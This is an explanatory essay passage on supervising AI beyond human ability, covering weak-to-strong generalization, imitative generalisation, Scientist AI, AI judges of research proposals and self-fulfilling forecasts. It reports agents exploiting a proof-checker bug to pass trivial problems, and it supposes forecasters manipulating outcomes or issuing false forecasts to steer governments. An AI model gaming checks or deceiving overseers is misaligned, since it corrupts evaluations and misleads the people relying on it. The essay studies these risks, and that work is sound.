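If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model would score 90 after training on true answers, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that scores 75 after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of that gap. GPT-4 recovered about half on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. GPT-4 did much worse when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer.

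Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explained part of the effect mathematically in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For squared errors, and under certain conditions, they proved that

error of the strong model ≤ error of the weak teacher − disagreement between the two

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement between the teacher and the strong model is 0.12, the strong model's error is at most 0.08. The strong model improves on the teacher because it can't reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. But the proof assumes that the strong model can form the correct rule by combining features it already has.

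In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a model without labels from any teacher. They had the model search for the set of labels that it judged to fit together best, then trained it on those labels. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. It failed when the "right" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out from any other.

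This is encouraging for knowledge the model already has in a convenient form, such as whether a proof is correct, but much less so for the meaning of a whale coda. Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways their experiment was too easy. A future model will have been trained on enough human text to imitate human errors very well, whereas GPT-4 had little training in imitating the errors of small models. People had also already written about the tasks GPT-4 was tested on, so its pretraining had probably supplied much of what the weak teacher lacked.

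### Learning notes that people can read

Paul Christiano's *Learning the Prior* (2020) addresses how a model generalises from cases people can label to cases they can't. Normally this depends on the network's inductive bias, which nobody can inspect. Christiano proposes relying instead on human judgement about which explanations are plausible. Beth Barnes describes the idea more simply in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021).

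Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow. A network might learn that snow means husky and then fail on a husky in a garden. So the developers search for a set of written notes, z, that would help a person label the photographs and that the person also finds believable. They look for the notes with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the notes, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person with the notes would give photograph x its correct label y. People then label new photographs with the help of the best notes, and a model learns to imitate them.

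Suppose one candidate note, "Huskies look like wolves", has a plausibility of 1 in 10 and gives each correct label a probability of 95 per cent. Another, "Any dog on snow is a husky", has a plausibility of 1 in 10,000 but fits every photograph perfectly. With 100 photographs and logarithms to base 2, the wolf note scores −3.3 − 7.4 = −10.7, which is higher than the snow note's −13.3. With 200 photographs, the wolf note falls to −18.1 and the snow note, still at −13.3, scores higher. If a shortcut fits even slightly better, enough data of the same kind will outweigh its low plausibility. To prevent this, the developers would have to find better notes about wolves or a photograph of a husky on grass.

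The method assumes that a superhuman model's knowledge fits into notes that people can use. The notes on a difficult subject might fill a library, and people would need AI assistants to navigate it, so they would again have to decide whether to trust an AI. The method also assumes that what people find plausible is a good guide to what is true. A physicist in 1900 would have given "space is curved near the Sun" a very low P(z).

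### A predictor with no goals of its own

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) would avoid training on human approval in the first place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI", a system built to explain observations and answer questions, with no aims in the world and no reward for pleasing anyone. One part generates theories, and another part works out what they imply. Its answers average over the theories according to how well the data supports them:

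P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose that, given the data, one theory of how a drug works has a probability of 60 per cent and its rival has 40 per cent. If the drug has a 95 per cent chance of being safe under the first theory and 30 per cent under the second, its overall chance of being safe is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. A doctor who could also see the two theories would know that an experiment to tell them apart would be far more useful than another opinion. A system that makes such estimates could also act as a guardrail for other AIs by blocking any action whose estimated chance of causing harm is too high.

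A system with no motive to please would be better than a reporter that learns to simulate its owner. But as with Solomonoff's prior, the starting weights of the theories decide the answer when there is no data. If the system doesn't generate the correct theory, the 69 per cent can be badly wrong without any sign of it. A network could only approximate the averaging, and the approximation can fail badly in rare situations, as Li and Teng showed. Somebody also has to know which variable in an alien theory corresponds to "the patient is safe", which is the same translation problem as in the vault example.

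### Using AI to judge AI

All of these methods would be easier to apply if AI systems could do part of the judging. This may become necessary in AI safety research, where AI could soon produce proposals faster than people can read them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well current models do this kind of judging.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, their estimated agreement was 53 per cent, hardly better than chance. Discussing the disagreements and dropping low-confidence scores raised it to 68 per cent. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale raised it to 77 per cent and left 92 pairs.

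Claude Fable 5 scored highest, preferring the same proposal as the experts in 60 per cent of these pairs. Even this result might be luck, because the margin of error with so few pairs is about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general tests at the time, scored near chance.

A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might well do better with more effort. The bigger problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell whether a low score comes from bad judgement or from a taste that differs from the experts' and might even be better. In *TasteVal*, where programs scored the results of experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts. It's hard to say how much of the contrast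 with *TASTE* comes from the kind of judgement involved and how much from having a real outcome to measure.

AI judges also have to withstand systems that try to get around them. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, but the researchers think that giving them this power could have contained it. This assumes that the watching agents would stay honest under pressure to join in, which many of their peers failed to do.

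### Predictions that change what they predict

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the only way to judge them that flattery can't bias, but a predictor that people trust can influence the outcomes. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If a respected AI announces 10 per cent, the customers leave their money where it is and the chance stays at 10 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, they all withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent, so either forecast would be perfectly calibrated.

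The alarming forecast gets the better Brier score even though it makes disaster more likely. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. A system that learns only from old records cannot exploit this, but one trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of its published forecasts could learn to make the world easier to predict, even if no one intended it.

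In other cases no public forecast can be right. If people take precautions only when the announced chance of an epidemic is above 50 per cent, and precautions cut the real chance from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, then any forecast above 50 per cent is too high and any other forecast is too low.

When people react more gradually, an announced forecast can still be accurate. Suppose that announcing a probability p leads to a real probability of 0.6 − 0.5p. Announcing 60 per cent leads to 30, announcing 30 leads to 45, then 37.5, and the sequence settles at 40 per cent, where the announced and real probabilities match. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made this argument from a theorem about fixed points, but doubted that people react so smoothly, since many see a huge difference between 49 and 50 per cent. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved a related result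 for models. If the population reacts weakly enough to a model's predictions, repeatedly retraining the model on the resulting data leads to a stable point. The model then fits the conditions it has helped to create, though another model might have led to better ones.

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes removing the incentive to influence events from an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. A random device would occasionally erase the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle would receive a score only for erased answers. It then does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which for the bank is 10 per cent. If the device erases one answer in 100, 1,000 training scores take 100,000 questions, and each score still has to wait for the outcome. The paper's other design lets the oracle choose only from a short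 list of answers, which leaves less room for manipulation.

Neither design gives a government what it most often wants, which is a forecast of what will happen if it acts on the advice. The government would have to ask separately about each possible action, and the system would have to distinguish the effects of an action from the effects of the circumstances in which people usually take it. FutureSearch, one of the forecasting companies that Astral Codex Ten tried, has since added a feature for such questions. But the government will take only one of the actions, so no one can ever check the forecasts for the others.

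A predictor's influence grows with its reputation. Another of the blog's readers noted that a trusted AI with aims of its own could steer governments by issuing false forecasts. Even an honest AI would have earned its reputation while few people were listening. If it had correctly forecast a hundred bank failures in that time, its next forecast would not be exchangeable with the first hundred, because every customer would read it.
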